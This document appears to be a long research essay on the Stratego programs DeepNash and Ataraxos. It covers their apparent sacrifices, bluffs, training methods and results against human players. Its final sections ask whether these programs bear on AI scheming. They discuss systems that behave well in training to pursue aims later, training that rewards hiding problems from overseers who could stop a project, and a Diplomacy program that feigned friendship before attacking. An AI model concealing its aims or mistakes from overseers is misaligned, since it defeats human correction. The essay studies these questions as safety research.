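An experiment with Ataraxos suggests how rough the assumption of equal likelihood is. Before each move, Ataraxos plays out possible continuations, filling in the hidden pieces with guesses from a belief model trained on its own games. Sokota and colleagues replaced those guesses with ones that would be right only if the opponent had placed and moved pieces at random. The program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, fell from 2218 to 2148. A 70-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 60% for the stronger side.

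So a piece's behaviour probably reveals something useful about its rank, but this test can't show how much. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ratings overlap (2177 to 2266 and 2108 to 2188). In both versions, the network that proposes moves and evaluates positions received the record of each piece's behaviour, so the weaker version still used some of that information.

Bad luck could also explain the two losses, and it is more likely than it might seem. If a player makes one Colonel attack and one Major attack in each game, both against pieces that have moved, both attacks fail in about 0.7% of games. If the targets have never moved, both fail in 5%. Over 50 games, the chance that both attacks fail in at least one game is 31% if the targets have moved and 92% if they haven't. Players often make more than two such attacks in a game, and the researchers could choose which games to publish.

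Three kinds of record from just before each exchange would help settle the question. DeepNash's value estimate would show whether the exchange left it better or worse off by its own assessment. A fall from 0.5 would mean that the losses hurt its prospects more than the information helped, while a rise from 0.2 would mean that its prospects improved despite the missing pieces. A list of the other available moves, with their probabilities, would show whether DeepNash had a safer choice and how consistently it preferred the risky one. An estimate of what the target piece was likely to be, based on its behaviour as well as the piece counts, would distinguish a bad bet from an unlucky one.

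Perolat and colleagues published none of these for the example. The announcement links to videos of four complete games, and if this game is one of them, a viewer could see how the Colonel and the Major were lost. But the moves alone wouldn't show what DeepNash estimated before making them.

On the published evidence, these losses are at least as likely to be failed gambles as sacrifices. Popular Science credits DeepNash with "calculated gambles", which would fit them well. Information still matters if they were gambles, because it partly makes up for a failed attack. A Colonel that attacks an unknown piece usually wins material, and when it loses, its owner at least learns where a Marshal, a General or a Bomb is. A program that had learned this would attack more boldly than one that counted only pieces, without ever trying to lose a Colonel.

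Human reactions don't help much in telling the two apart. According to Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos takes gambles that people consider arrogant but that seem to them to pay off uncannily often. A program that judged the odds better than its opponents would give that impression.

### The Captain that DeepNash left alone

In the second example, DeepNash could have captured an enemy Captain (rank 6) with its hidden General (rank 9), but it gave that move a probability of zero. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the General's identity secret was probably worth more than capturing the Captain.

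This is clearer evidence than the lost Major and Colonel. A General always beats a Captain, so a failed gamble can't be the explanation. The published position also shows the choice DeepNash faced, including the move it rejected. If the researchers' explanation is right, DeepNash gave up a certain, immediate gain for an advantage spread over the rest of the game.

Counting pieces gives an estimate of part of that advantage. If all 33 of DeepNash's movable pieces have moved but are still hidden, an enemy Colonel that attacks one of them has a 2 in 33 chance, or about 6%, of losing to the Marshal or the General. Once the General is known, only the Marshal among the other 32 can beat the Colonel, so the risk falls to about 3%. Over ten such attacks, the opponent would expect to lose about 0.6 Colonels if the General were hidden and 0.3 if it were known.

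By that measure alone, if a Captain is worth about 30% of a Colonel, taking the Captain breaks even. But the enemy Marshal can also hunt a known General, and weaker pieces can avoid it. Leaving the Captain alone is therefore reasonable, though not obviously right.

Declining the capture also gives the opponent some evidence. Seven of the 33 movable pieces outrank a Captain. An opponent who expected any of those seven to take the Captain would conclude that the General was one of the other 26, and might then lose a Major by attacking it. The refusal would then work as a negative bluff.

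Even an opponent who knew DeepNash's habits would learn little about a piece that declined to take a Captain. Suppose DeepNash's Colonels and Majors always take Captains, and its Marshal, General and weaker pieces never do. After a refusal, the piece could still be any of 28, and the chance that it is the General rises only from 3.0% to 3.6%. Capturing the Captain would have raised it to 100%.

The researchers say secrecy was "probably" the reason, and their caution is appropriate because DeepNash could have had other reasons to leave the Captain alone. The General might have been guarding something, or taking the Captain might have put the General within reach of the Marshal. If the Captain was trapped, DeepNash also had little reason to hurry, since its training rewarded a late win as much as an early one. An estimate of the position's value after the capture would have helped to separate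 these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

"No probability" may also overstate how firmly the network rejected the move, since the finished program drops any move below 3%.

If secrecy was the reason, hiding the General was worth more than a Captain in that position. In their hand-written memory heuristic, the developers assumed that a General will take a known Colonel when it can do so safely, which suggests that hiding the General is worth less than a Colonel. That leaves a wide range, and the upper limit reflects the developers' assumption, so it isn't evidence of what DeepNash learned.

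DeepNash could also hide the identities of its pieces by not moving them. An enemy General that attacks a piece that has moved loses only if that piece is the Marshal, a 1 in 33 chance (3%). A piece that has never moved could also be a Bomb, which raises the risk to 7 in 40 (17.5%). A weak piece is therefore safer if it stays still, but then it can do nothing else.

Physics Today reports that in some games DeepNash "purposefully" left certain pieces unmoved to keep its opponent unsure of their rank. That may be so, but a piece can also stay still because other moves are more urgent. In a game of average human length, DeepNash has about 190 turns for its 33 movable pieces, and a long chase can use dozens of those turns on one piece.

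## How strong DeepNash was, and what Ataraxos changed

DeepNash's odd moves are easier to interpret if we know roughly how well it played. When a world champion loses a Colonel early, there was probably a good reason for the risk, but a mediocre player may have blundered. DeepNash was much better than mediocre but some way below the best human players, whom Ataraxos has since surpassed.

### DeepNash's results

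In DeepMind's tests, DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. That proves only basic competence, because two strong programs can both beat a weak bot nearly every time, even if one is better than the other. Ataraxos later won 97 to 99 games out of 100 against each of five hand-written bots, and Sokota and colleagues treat such scores only as a sanity check.

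DeepNash played people on Gravon in April 2022. It won 42 of the 50 ranked games that counted and reached third place in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. DeepMind's announcement (2022) described the wins as an 84% win rate against "top expert human players".

DeepNash played 50 games on Gravon, which puts its true win rate there between about 71% and 92%. The strength of its opponents is less clear. According to Sokota and colleagues, most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played in 2022, and those who remained were far from the top human level. The site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. DeepNash earned its place in the all-time ranking, which also covers Gravon's busier years, by beating people who were still playing in 2022.

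The opponents also didn't know they were facing a fixed program in an official test, so they may not have tried as hard as in a tournament, and they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly.

These criticisms come from the developers of a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support them. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. Sokota and colleagues, citing coverage by the website Stratego News, write that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. One of them was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

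Winning 68% of games at a world championship is still impressive, and Stratego News reported in its headline that DeepNash had surprised top players. The drop from 84% to 68% could be chance, since samples this small would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The losses to the highest-ranked players are more informative than the percentage. DeepNash probably played like a strong tournament player who was not quite among the best, so its unusual choices are worth taking seriously but may be wrong.

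### How Ataraxos learns to play

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues first described Ataraxos in November 2025, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Like DeepNash, it starts from random play and learns from games against itself, but it divides the work among three networks and searches before every move. All three are transformers, the type of neural network that language models use.

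The setup network places pieces on the 40 squares one at a time, row by row, and each choice depends on the pieces it has already placed. The move network then plays the game from that setup. The two networks train separately, but the results of the same games help to train both.

DeepNash uses one network for both deployment and movement. Sokota and colleagues gave Ataraxos a separate network for each because the two tasks are so different. Besides the different training signals described earlier, deployment needed larger updates and a stronger push toward variety.

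Learning to deploy mattered a great deal. In a single test run that used random deployments and also lacked distributed training, the program's improvement flattened out. Random deployments are weak, and they also trained the move network on unrealistic opponent setups.

Ataraxos, like R-NaD, uses a penalty to keep its policy close to a reference policy. DeepNash's reference policy changes from round to round, while the strength of the penalty stays the same. Ataraxos's move network keeps the same reference policy throughout training, one that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The penalty on this network weakens as training goes on.

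The updates also get smaller. One control on their size is the learning rate, which sets how far the network's settings move at each step. Ataraxos trained for about 42,000 iterations, and the published formulas give these values along the way:

| Iteration | Strength of the penalty | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
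| 42,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

Over the course of training, the penalty becomes about 24 times weaker and the learning rate 20 times lower. Early on, large updates help the program improve quickly, and the strong penalty keeps them from causing the cycling that occurs in plain self-play. Later, a strong penalty would keep the program too close to random play, so it has to weaken. The updates then have to shrink too, because a weaker penalty damps them less.

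Three other controls limit the updates. One caps the benefit of changing a move's probability in a single update, one penalises departures from the policy that played the latest games, and one limits the overall size of each adjustment to the network.

Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to an energy reserve. If the penalty weakens too slowly, the program never becomes strong. If it weakens too fast, the program improves rapidly at first, but its play loses its randomness. It can then learn little more and is often easy to exploit.

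To check for steady progress, the researchers saved 22 versions of the program during training and had them play each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, some later versions should have lost to much older ones, so the results are good evidence against cycling, though they can't rule out a weakness all the versions shared.

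Ataraxos applies its penalty only to the current decision, while DeepNash adds its penalty to the rewards for the rest of the game. Ataraxos's value function therefore predicts only the final result, with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Separate probabilities would have made it easier to interpret DeepNash's rating of 0.403 after it lost the Major and the Colonel.

### Guessing the hidden pieces and looking ahead

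After self-play training ends, the third network, a belief model, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from games the finished program plays against itself. The researchers' simulator records the identity of every piece, so it can supply the correct answers. The belief model predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, so after predicting that one piece is the Marshal, it can learn not to predict a second Marshal.

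The belief model has 57.1 million adjustable settings, about four times as many as the move network's 14.7 million. It learns only from Ataraxos's own play, which differs from how people play. To help it handle unfamiliar play, the researchers used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Suppose Ataraxos has 25 legal moves. It first samples about 40 complete guesses at the hidden pieces from the belief model, which produces likelier arrangements more often. It then tries every legal move against every guess, for a total of about 1,000 playouts. In each playout, the move network plays both sides until each player has made 20 moves, and the value function rates the resulting position. The estimated value of a move is the average rating over its playouts.

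Ataraxos doesn't simply choose the move with the highest estimate. It makes one more regularised update, like those in training but only for the current decision:

new π(a) is proportional to [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, π is the move network's policy, and ρ is the random reference policy. The exponents 0.002 and 0.02 set how strongly each policy affects the result.

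Suppose there are only two serious moves. The network gives a quiet move 70% and a Scout's chase 30%, the random policy makes them equally likely, and the search rates them 0.10 and 0.12. The formula slightly softens the network's odds for the chase, to 0.46 to 1. The difference in value then multiplies those odds by exp(0.02/0.022), or about 2.5, which makes them about 1.15 to 1. The chase's probability therefore rises from 30% to 53%. Ataraxos then picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

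So the search adjusts a mixed strategy without replacing it. It also takes little enough computation to use in Stratego, because Ataraxos needs only a sample of the roughly 10^33 possible arrangements.

A playout covers only 40 moves, whereas self-play games average about 1,280 moves. If a sacrifice pays off 300 moves later, the search can account for that only through the value function's rating of the position at the end of the playout.

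### The difference in cost

Sokota and colleagues worked on university computers, and their program was far cheaper to train:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 graphics processors, then 4 for the belief model |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, plus 4 days for the belief model |
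| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

DeepNash therefore cost at least 375 times as much as Ataraxos. Some of the saving came from newer chips and a simulator designed to process about 10 million moves a second. Ataraxos also learned more from each game, so it needed far fewer of them.

Ataraxos differs from DeepNash in more than its learning rule. It also has different networks, a fuller record of past behaviour and a filter on its training data. Its strength changed when the researchers removed any one of the filter, the shrinking learning rate or the weakening penalty. Nobody has trained two Stratego programs that differ only in whether they use R-NaD or Ataraxos's method, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in strength came from the learning rule.

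### Ataraxos against people

Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if each draw counts as half a win. Niemeijer has won 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. Sokota and colleagues write that no one has won by such a margin at the highest level of human play, where even the best players have to take risks and results are usually very close.

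The series avoided most of the problems with the Gravon games. Niemeijer knew he was playing a program that would not adapt to him. The games were spread over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Because Ataraxos's strategy was fixed, Niemeijer could look for a weakness and use it again. Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. But the strategy randomized Ataraxos's deployments and moves, so Niemeijer could not just repeat a winning game.

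If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been 17/65,536, or about 1 in 3,900. This assumes the games were independent, which isn't quite true when one player is learning from game to game, but luck is still a very unlikely explanation for the result.

Twenty games are still a limited test of whether Ataraxos can be exploited. A person who found a subtle weakness in the fifteenth game would have had only five games left to use it, whereas a program trained solely to beat Ataraxos could play millions.

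At the World Championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also played anyone who wanted a game, winning 38 and losing 2. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 games in the same setting two years earlier. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but the two programs didn't face the same group of players, and neither set of games was a controlled test.

Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepNash's code no longer runs. Zewe reports that Ataraxos outperformed the next best models, and it is very probably stronger than DeepNash too, though the evidence is indirect. The clearest evidence is that Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 and then lost heavily to Ataraxos.

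### Where the skill comes from

Ataraxos could owe its strength to the search, the belief model or the move network. To separate them, the researchers changed one part at a time and measured the program's Elo rating:

| Version | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| Full search, 40 moves deep | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |
| Search 10 moves deep | 2189 | 2165 to 2215 |
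| Full search, guesses that assume random play | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 |
| Full search, no pull toward the trained policy | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 |

Search adds 123 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the network playing alone. Most of that gain doesn't require looking far ahead, since a search only 10 moves deep, or 5 by each side, adds 94 points. The other 29 could be chance, because the intervals for the two results overlap.

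Shortening Ataraxos's search to a quarter of its depth lowered its Elo only slightly. The drop should have been large if its long-range play came mainly from calculating ahead, so the result suggests that much of that play is already in the trained network, in how it chooses moves and rates positions. This is an inference, since Elo measures overall strength and none of these tests looked at long-range play separately.

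A search that assumes random play still beats the network alone by 53 points, and here the intervals don't overlap. So looking ahead helps even with crude guesses about the hidden pieces, though the better guesses probably help more.

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that search without the pull toward the trained policy makes the program much worse than no search at all. This version is 362 points below the move network and would be expected to score only about 11% against it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfits to quirks of the move network, finding moves that work against simulated copies of itself but fail against anyone else.

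The formula suggests another reason. Removing the pull also changes the exponent outside the brackets from 1/0.022 to 1/0.002, so small differences in value have a much larger effect. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.02, which could easily be an error in the estimates, would raise the probability of the Scout's chase from 30% to more than 99.99%. The program would almost stop mixing its moves. Because the test removed the pull and raised the exponent together, it can't show which did more damage.

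In either case, the trained policy seems to contain knowledge that a 40-move search can't replace. How often the program should bluff depends on what it would do with other hidden pieces, and a few playouts from one position give little information about that.

Results in Barrage also show how much the network can do by itself. The belief model wasn't ready when that evaluation began, so the move network first played without search against three of the four top-ranked players:

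| Opponent | World rank | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The network won all three of its series without looking ahead, although its lead over Niemeijer was small and could have been luck. With search, its score against him rose from 55% to 67%, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent with the same distribution of deployments.

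Barrage games are usually shorter than full games, so these series are weaker evidence about payoffs that take hundreds of moves. Sokota and colleagues don't report a match in full Stratego between a top player and the network alone. A score of 85% against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, so if the network alone were 123 points weaker, it would still be expected to score about 74%. This estimate is rough because Elo differences measured against one set of opponents are poor predictors of results against another. The researchers warn that they are especially unreliable in Stratego, where so much of good play is random.

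### What players noticed

People who played Ataraxos said its style differed from that of the best human players. When deploying its pieces, it more often places strong ones near the front, puts Bombs in the two rows nearest the enemy, and hides its Flag in a back corner, a position people find hard to defend. Players generally found its deployments less predictable than those of people.

They also found it difficult to guess a piece's rank from how Ataraxos moved it. Its training against copies of itself may explain this. Ataraxos's input keeps permanent records of how each piece has behaved, so a copy that moved its Marshal in a recognisable way would have faced an opponent able to detect the pattern.

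Players noticed that Ataraxos keeps its Scouts until late in the game more often than people do. Scouts have more open space to cross when fewer pieces are left. Identifying one piece early on may not change much, because so many others are still unknown. Ataraxos seems to save some of these low-value pieces to gather information later.

This contrasts with DeepNash's best-known example, in which it lost several pieces early and learned where most of the opponent's strong pieces were. The two are consistent, since an early discovery can be worth more than a late one in some positions. But the stronger program's play gives no reason to think that sacrificing pieces early for information is generally good.

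Players saw Ataraxos use some bluffs sparingly and make others that people consider far too risky, but the published account doesn't identify these bluffs or give their success rates.

Ataraxos was better than people at long-term positional play, the strength most relevant to delayed payoff. Players also thought it was unusually good at defending, punishing mistakes, moving from the middle of the game to the end, and playing when it knew less than its opponent. All of these strengths would help a program that accepts a loss now for a gain later, but they would help just as much in games where it never makes a sacrifice.

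These are impressions, and the paper doesn't include counts to support most of them. Hindsight may have influenced some. For example, players said Ataraxos seemed uncannily lucky, with the right pieces always in the right places. It won 53 of its 60 games against Niemeijer and the championship visitors, so its opponents mostly saw gambles that had turned out well or at least hadn't lost it the game.

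Researchers could easily check some of the claims by counting the Scouts left after 200 moves in Ataraxos's games and in games between top players, or by measuring how accurately experts guess the rank of a moving piece. Viewers can replay all 20 games of the series in AtaraxosAI's online archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

Players thought Ataraxos was more willing than people to take a draw in the opening when trying to make progress would, on average, leave it worse off. Sokota and colleagues cite its eleventh game against Niemeijer as an example.

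A draw counts as 0, so if the estimates are right and every way of continuing the fight has an expected result of, say, −0.05, the draw is better. If both players refuse to attack first, the online rules end the game as a draw after 200 moves without a battle. A person might attack anyway out of impatience or in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Ataraxos's self-play games also end in draws much more often than games between people, so the eleventh game fits how it usually plays.

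It also shows Ataraxos passing up a chance to gain information. Attacking first would have revealed something about Niemeijer's deployment, but it would also have exposed one of Ataraxos's own pieces and might have lost it. According to the researchers, the program's best option was to avoid revealing pieces on either side.

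## What a long game with lasting secrets adds to the evidence on delayed payoff

Some AI safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a trained system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. Such a system would have to pass up things it wants and hide its aims until it had a chance to act. DeepNash might be evidence that training can produce some of these abilities, since it hides strong pieces from its opponent and may sometimes give up material for a later gain.

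### What scheming requires

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

A schemer has to understand that it is in training and how the training works. It also has to care about something beyond the current "episode", roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes a system to do well. Finally, behaving well in training has to be a promising way to get what it cares about.

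DeepNash's episode is a single game, because its training scores each move only by the result of that game. The same is true of Ataraxos, although the result influences the training of its early moves less directly. Carlsmith warns that an episode in this sense can differ from what engineers usually call an episode.

Each episode of DeepNash's training is one full game, so a sacrifice that helps it 300 moves later still helps it within the episode. A schemer, meaning an AI system that waits for a chance to seize power, would benefit only after the episode, where training has never rewarded it. DeepNash trained on billions of finished games in which early decisions led to a win or a loss. A schemer waiting for its first chance would have no such experience, so it would have to work out that waiting was worthwhile.

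Stratego is closer to a milder case that Carlsmith also describes, in which a system that cares only about the current episode might still hide misbehaviour from people who would otherwise stop it partway through. In a long episode, this can look much like a schemer's long-term planning. An AI scored on the final result of a year-long research project could be in this position.

DeepNash doesn't seem to be a standard example in the safety literature. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, partly as lessons for safety. Its chapter on games covers the Go program AlphaGo, the poker program Libratus and two programs for the board game Diplomacy, but not DeepNash. Carlsmith acknowledges that the main reasons for concern about schemers have so far been theoretical, so evidence from a real system would be useful.

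### The case that Stratego adds something

DeepNash had to learn whether early losses were worthwhile from results that were often hundreds of moves away. That alone isn't new, since chess programs can also learn from the final result and give up pieces for a long-term advantage, although a chess game is only about a fifth as long.

Keeping a secret for a long time also takes very reliable restraint. A chess sacrifice can be a single decision, but a hidden General is useful only if its player keeps choosing not to expose it. If a General has 20 tempting chances to capture something and the policy takes each one 5% of the time, the General stays hidden through all 20 in only 36% of games. At 1%, it stays hidden in 82%.

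DeepNash showed this kind of restraint when it left the Captain alone. Its trimming rule may have helped by preventing occasional lapses. A player that lapsed 3% of the time would expose its General in 46% of games with 20 such chances.

DeepNash also showed this restraint with almost no search, so the restraint must come mostly from the trained network and not from calculating ahead. This matters for the safety argument, which is about what training can put into a network.

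DeepNash's games against a program called Celsius1.1 provide a little evidence about the opposite strategy, playing for quick gains. DeepNash won 97.9% of the 800 games and lost about 17. In most of those losses, according to Perolat and colleagues, Celsius1.1 had used a high-ranking piece to make captures early on. They add that this usually failed, which suggests that exposing a strong piece for early captures works poorly against DeepNash. But Celsius1.1 was much weaker overall, so it may have lost for other reasons.

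### How long the gains took

The published bluffs all worked within a few moves. Even if DeepNash gave up its Major and Colonel on purpose, the record doesn't show when the information it gained made a difference. In the Captain example, what DeepNash gave up is clear, but no later event shows that keeping the General hidden made up for it. DeepMind published no measurement of the time between a move and its benefit in any of these cases.

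Short delays are also easier to publish, because a bluff that works in four moves fits in one diagram, while a secret that helps a little on each of 300 moves doesn't. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how often DeepNash's gains come late. They don't prove the claim of long delays, which rests mostly on indirect evidence from the reward and the length of the games.

That indirect evidence is also incomplete. A reward that arrives after 600 moves lets a program learn to pursue delayed gains, but the program could win most of its games through good decisions that each bring a benefit within 20 moves.

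### Patience without a plan

A program can hold back for many turns without representing the future gain as a goal. For example, DeepNash might value a position at 0.20 while its General is hidden. Using the General to capture a Captain would add 0.06 for the material and subtract 0.09 for revealing the General, leaving 0.17. A program that picked the higher number would decline the capture, and it would decline again on the next turn if the numbers were similar. If it did nothing more than repeat this comparison for 50 turns, an observer might still credit it with a patient plan.

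DeepNash may not make that comparison, since its policy doesn't use the value function before each move. If it hides the General for 200 moves, that is because hiding was the more likely choice each time.

For some safety purposes, it hardly matters whether a system conceals its mistakes out of habit or by reasoning from a goal, because the concealment is equally hard to catch. But a habit formed in training is likely to fail when circumstances change, whereas a system that reasons from a goal could adapt. DeepNash's behaviour is not evidence for the kind of reasoning Carlsmith attributes to schemers, which work back from a long-term goal to the usefulness of performing well. Carlsmith even suggests that this extra work might hurt their performance enough for training to select against them.

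Another problem is that DeepNash's reward doesn't include pieces. A human player counting pieces would see the loss of a Colonel as a sacrifice, but if it raises the chance of winning, DeepNash gives up nothing that its training rewards. A system that gave up reward now for more reward later would be a better example of delayed payoff.

DeepNash's sacrifice of a Colonel differs from an ordinary investment, such as paying for a university course. The student also expects to come out ahead, but feels the loss of the money at once. DeepNash received no immediate penalty for losing a Colonel, so its training only had to learn what the piece was worth, without also learning to accept a penalty for a later gain.

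### The horizon it trained on

DeepNash practised whole games of Stratego billions of times before playing the same full game against opponents. Its play is therefore little evidence of whether a system would look further ahead than its training rewarded, as scheming requires.

However, developers want systems that can handle long tasks, and Carlsmith expects them to have incentives to train for this. DeepNash is a relevant precedent for such training because it suggests that a reward at the end of a long task can teach useful restraint along the way. Carlsmith also suggests training on shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming. DeepNash's results are consistent with that advice but don't test it.

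In a much smaller game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result depends strongly on what training takes into account. Two players meet many times, and each does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better overall if they cooperate. Dharna and colleagues recount that programs trained independently on this game kept betraying each other. With a method called LOLA, each program also accounted for how its moves would change what the other learned, and the programs discovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other player betrays it.

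Even in a tiny game, ordinary training can miss a delayed gain. LOLA's training also took into account effects that would appear only after the opponent's next round of learning, whereas DeepNash's training never credited a move for changing how its opponent would play in later games.

### Hiding pieces and hiding aims

DeepNash hides pieces from its opponent, which is part of the game, but it had no reason to hide anything from its developers, who could look at every piece at any time without affecting who won. DeepNash also received a record of what its opponent could know about each piece, while a schemer would have to work out what its overseers knew.

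In the milder case, though, the overseer plays much the same role as the opponent. If people can stop a long project when they notice a problem, and stopping it lowers the final score, training will favour hiding the problem. Stratego supports the general point that self-play can teach concealment when discovery makes winning less likely.

This kind of concealment should be easier to deal with than a schemer's. Carlsmith expects a system that seeks only reward within the episode to respond more readily than a schemer would to tests that honestly reward it for revealing its aims. By analogy, if Stratego gave a large enough bonus for announcing where the General was, DeepNash would soon learn through self-play to announce it. A schemer might refuse such a reward to protect something it expected to gain after the test.

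### A cost with a known repayment time

The online strategy game Generals.io has a clearer example of delayed payoff, because its rules determine how long players take to recover the units they use in one common move. Two players spread armies across a grid, seeing only the area around their own squares, and try to capture each other's base. They can also capture neutral castles, each defended by 40 to 50 units. Capturing a castle uses up as many units as are defending it, after which the castle produces one new unit every two turns.

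A castle therefore takes 80 to 100 turns to replace the units a player gives up for it. Until then the player is weaker, and the opponent can see the drop in total army size on a public scoreboard. The program that Straka and colleagues trained played games against itself that lasted about 730 turns on average, so replacing these units takes roughly an eighth of a typical game.

The program learned from wins and losses alone, with no discount for later results. But its training used a λ of 0.9 to judge moves, which gives estimates more than 80 turns ahead only about 0.02% of the weight. So a castle's later benefit must influence the decision to capture it mainly through the value function, as delayed benefits do in Ataraxos.

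The final reward wasn't enough to start the learning in full-sized games, because a program that moved at random almost never found the opponent's base. Straka and colleagues therefore brought the payoff closer by first placing the bases 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance in five stages, up to 17 to 28 steps, moving on each time the program won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random.

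*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), a developer's account of the project, describes an earlier program that learned first from human games and then from self-play on a much smaller budget. When its rewards depended only on whether it won or lost, the program settled into all-out attack and never invested in castles. Versions that received extra rewards for gaining land, units and castles sometimes made that investment.

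The later program evidently does capture castles, since Straka and colleagues report that many parts of its network change what they respond to after the first capture. It had far more experience than the earlier program, but it also used a different type of network and didn't start from human games, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, the earlier program shows that an end-of-game reward doesn't guarantee that a program will learn to invest. The extra rewards also sped up early learning in a controlled test of the newer training method. Programs that received them led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48.

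Straka also describes how a discount factor, which makes later results count for less, would change the program's play. A losing program would gain by stalling, because a delayed loss is penalized less, and a winning program would gain by rushing, even when that gives its opponent a chance to recover. Straka gives no measurements of this, but it follows from the arithmetic. A program's apparent patience can therefore depend on the discount factor its developers chose.

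Castle captures are visible in replays, and the researchers have released all of the program's ladder games. Anyone could count the captures, check when each castle had made up for what the program lost in taking it, and compare them with similar positions where the program left a castle alone. Stratego has no measure this simple, because the rules don't set how much a secret is worth or when it helps.

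### Sacrifices that people could see

One anecdote comes from Diplomacy, in which players command European powers before the First World War and can see every army and fleet. Meta AI's program Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland and so could no longer build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

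The loss and the recovery are both much easier to identify than they are with DeepNash's lost Major and Colonel. Zijlstra also said that Diplodocus tended to give up areas that people would defend and move into safer ones. But this account comes from one expert recalling memorable games, and Diplodocus may have had no good way to hold its homeland in that position.

Another of Zijlstra's games was closer to scheming. Diplodocus repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical purpose, which seemed to signal friendship. Once Zijlstra began to cooperate and left some areas lightly defended, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. It may have given up very little by helping, and the reward still came within the same game. Diplodocus had also learned partly from human play, where false friendship is common, so it may have been imitating people in a way that DeepNash's bluffs can't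 be.

Dharna and colleagues suggest another explanation for some of these surprises. Reward-trained programs are trained to get the best average result, while human experts often keep a safety margin to avoid disaster. A move that looks like a patient sacrifice may be a risk that people would rather not take. DeepNash's lost Colonel could be an example.

### Whether the behaviour carries over

The methods behind Ataraxos also work in games other than Stratego. Sokota and colleagues used them to train programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Straka and colleagues borrowed several of the techniques for Generals.io. But each game had its own separately trained network, so the results don't show whether patience learned in one game would appear in another.

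Results in Hanabi also show that this kind of training doesn't make programs secretive in general. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they win by giving each other hints within strict limits. The two-player version of Ataraxos, using search, averaged 24.65 points out of 25. Broadly the same approach produced one program that hides information from an opponent and another that shares it with a partner, so the secrecy in Stratego seems to come from the game's incentives.

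Ataraxos did face one small change of horizon, because the draw limit was twice as long in its matches as in training. Sokota and colleagues gave the network the number of moves since the last battle as a fraction of the limit, so 80 quiet moves appeared as 0.8 in training and 0.4 in the match. The fraction therefore covered the same range as in training but rose half as fast. The program played superbly under the longer limit, but this is only weak evidence that it can wait longer for a payoff than it did in training.

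Neither Stratego program can show whether its behaviour would spread to other kinds of work, because it can only arrange and move pieces. A better test would use a language model that can play games and do other tasks. Researchers could train one copy on long games with hidden information and another on the same amount of short games, then give both copies unrelated tasks in which accepting a lower score now leads to a higher one later. They could also check whether either copy had become more likely to conceal its mistakes.

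### Experiments that Ataraxos makes possible

Other researchers can use Ataraxos's public code to run experiments that nobody can now run on DeepNash, and the program is cheap enough for them to retrain if necessary.

The simplest experiment would measure what a secret is worth. Ataraxos's input marks which of its own pieces are still hidden and records how likely each possible identity looks to the opponent. A researcher could take a position with a hidden General, change the input to show it as revealed, and record how much the estimated result falls, then do the same with a Sergeant for comparison. Since the network predicts wins, draws and losses separately, the results would also show whether secrecy produces more wins or only turns losses into draws.

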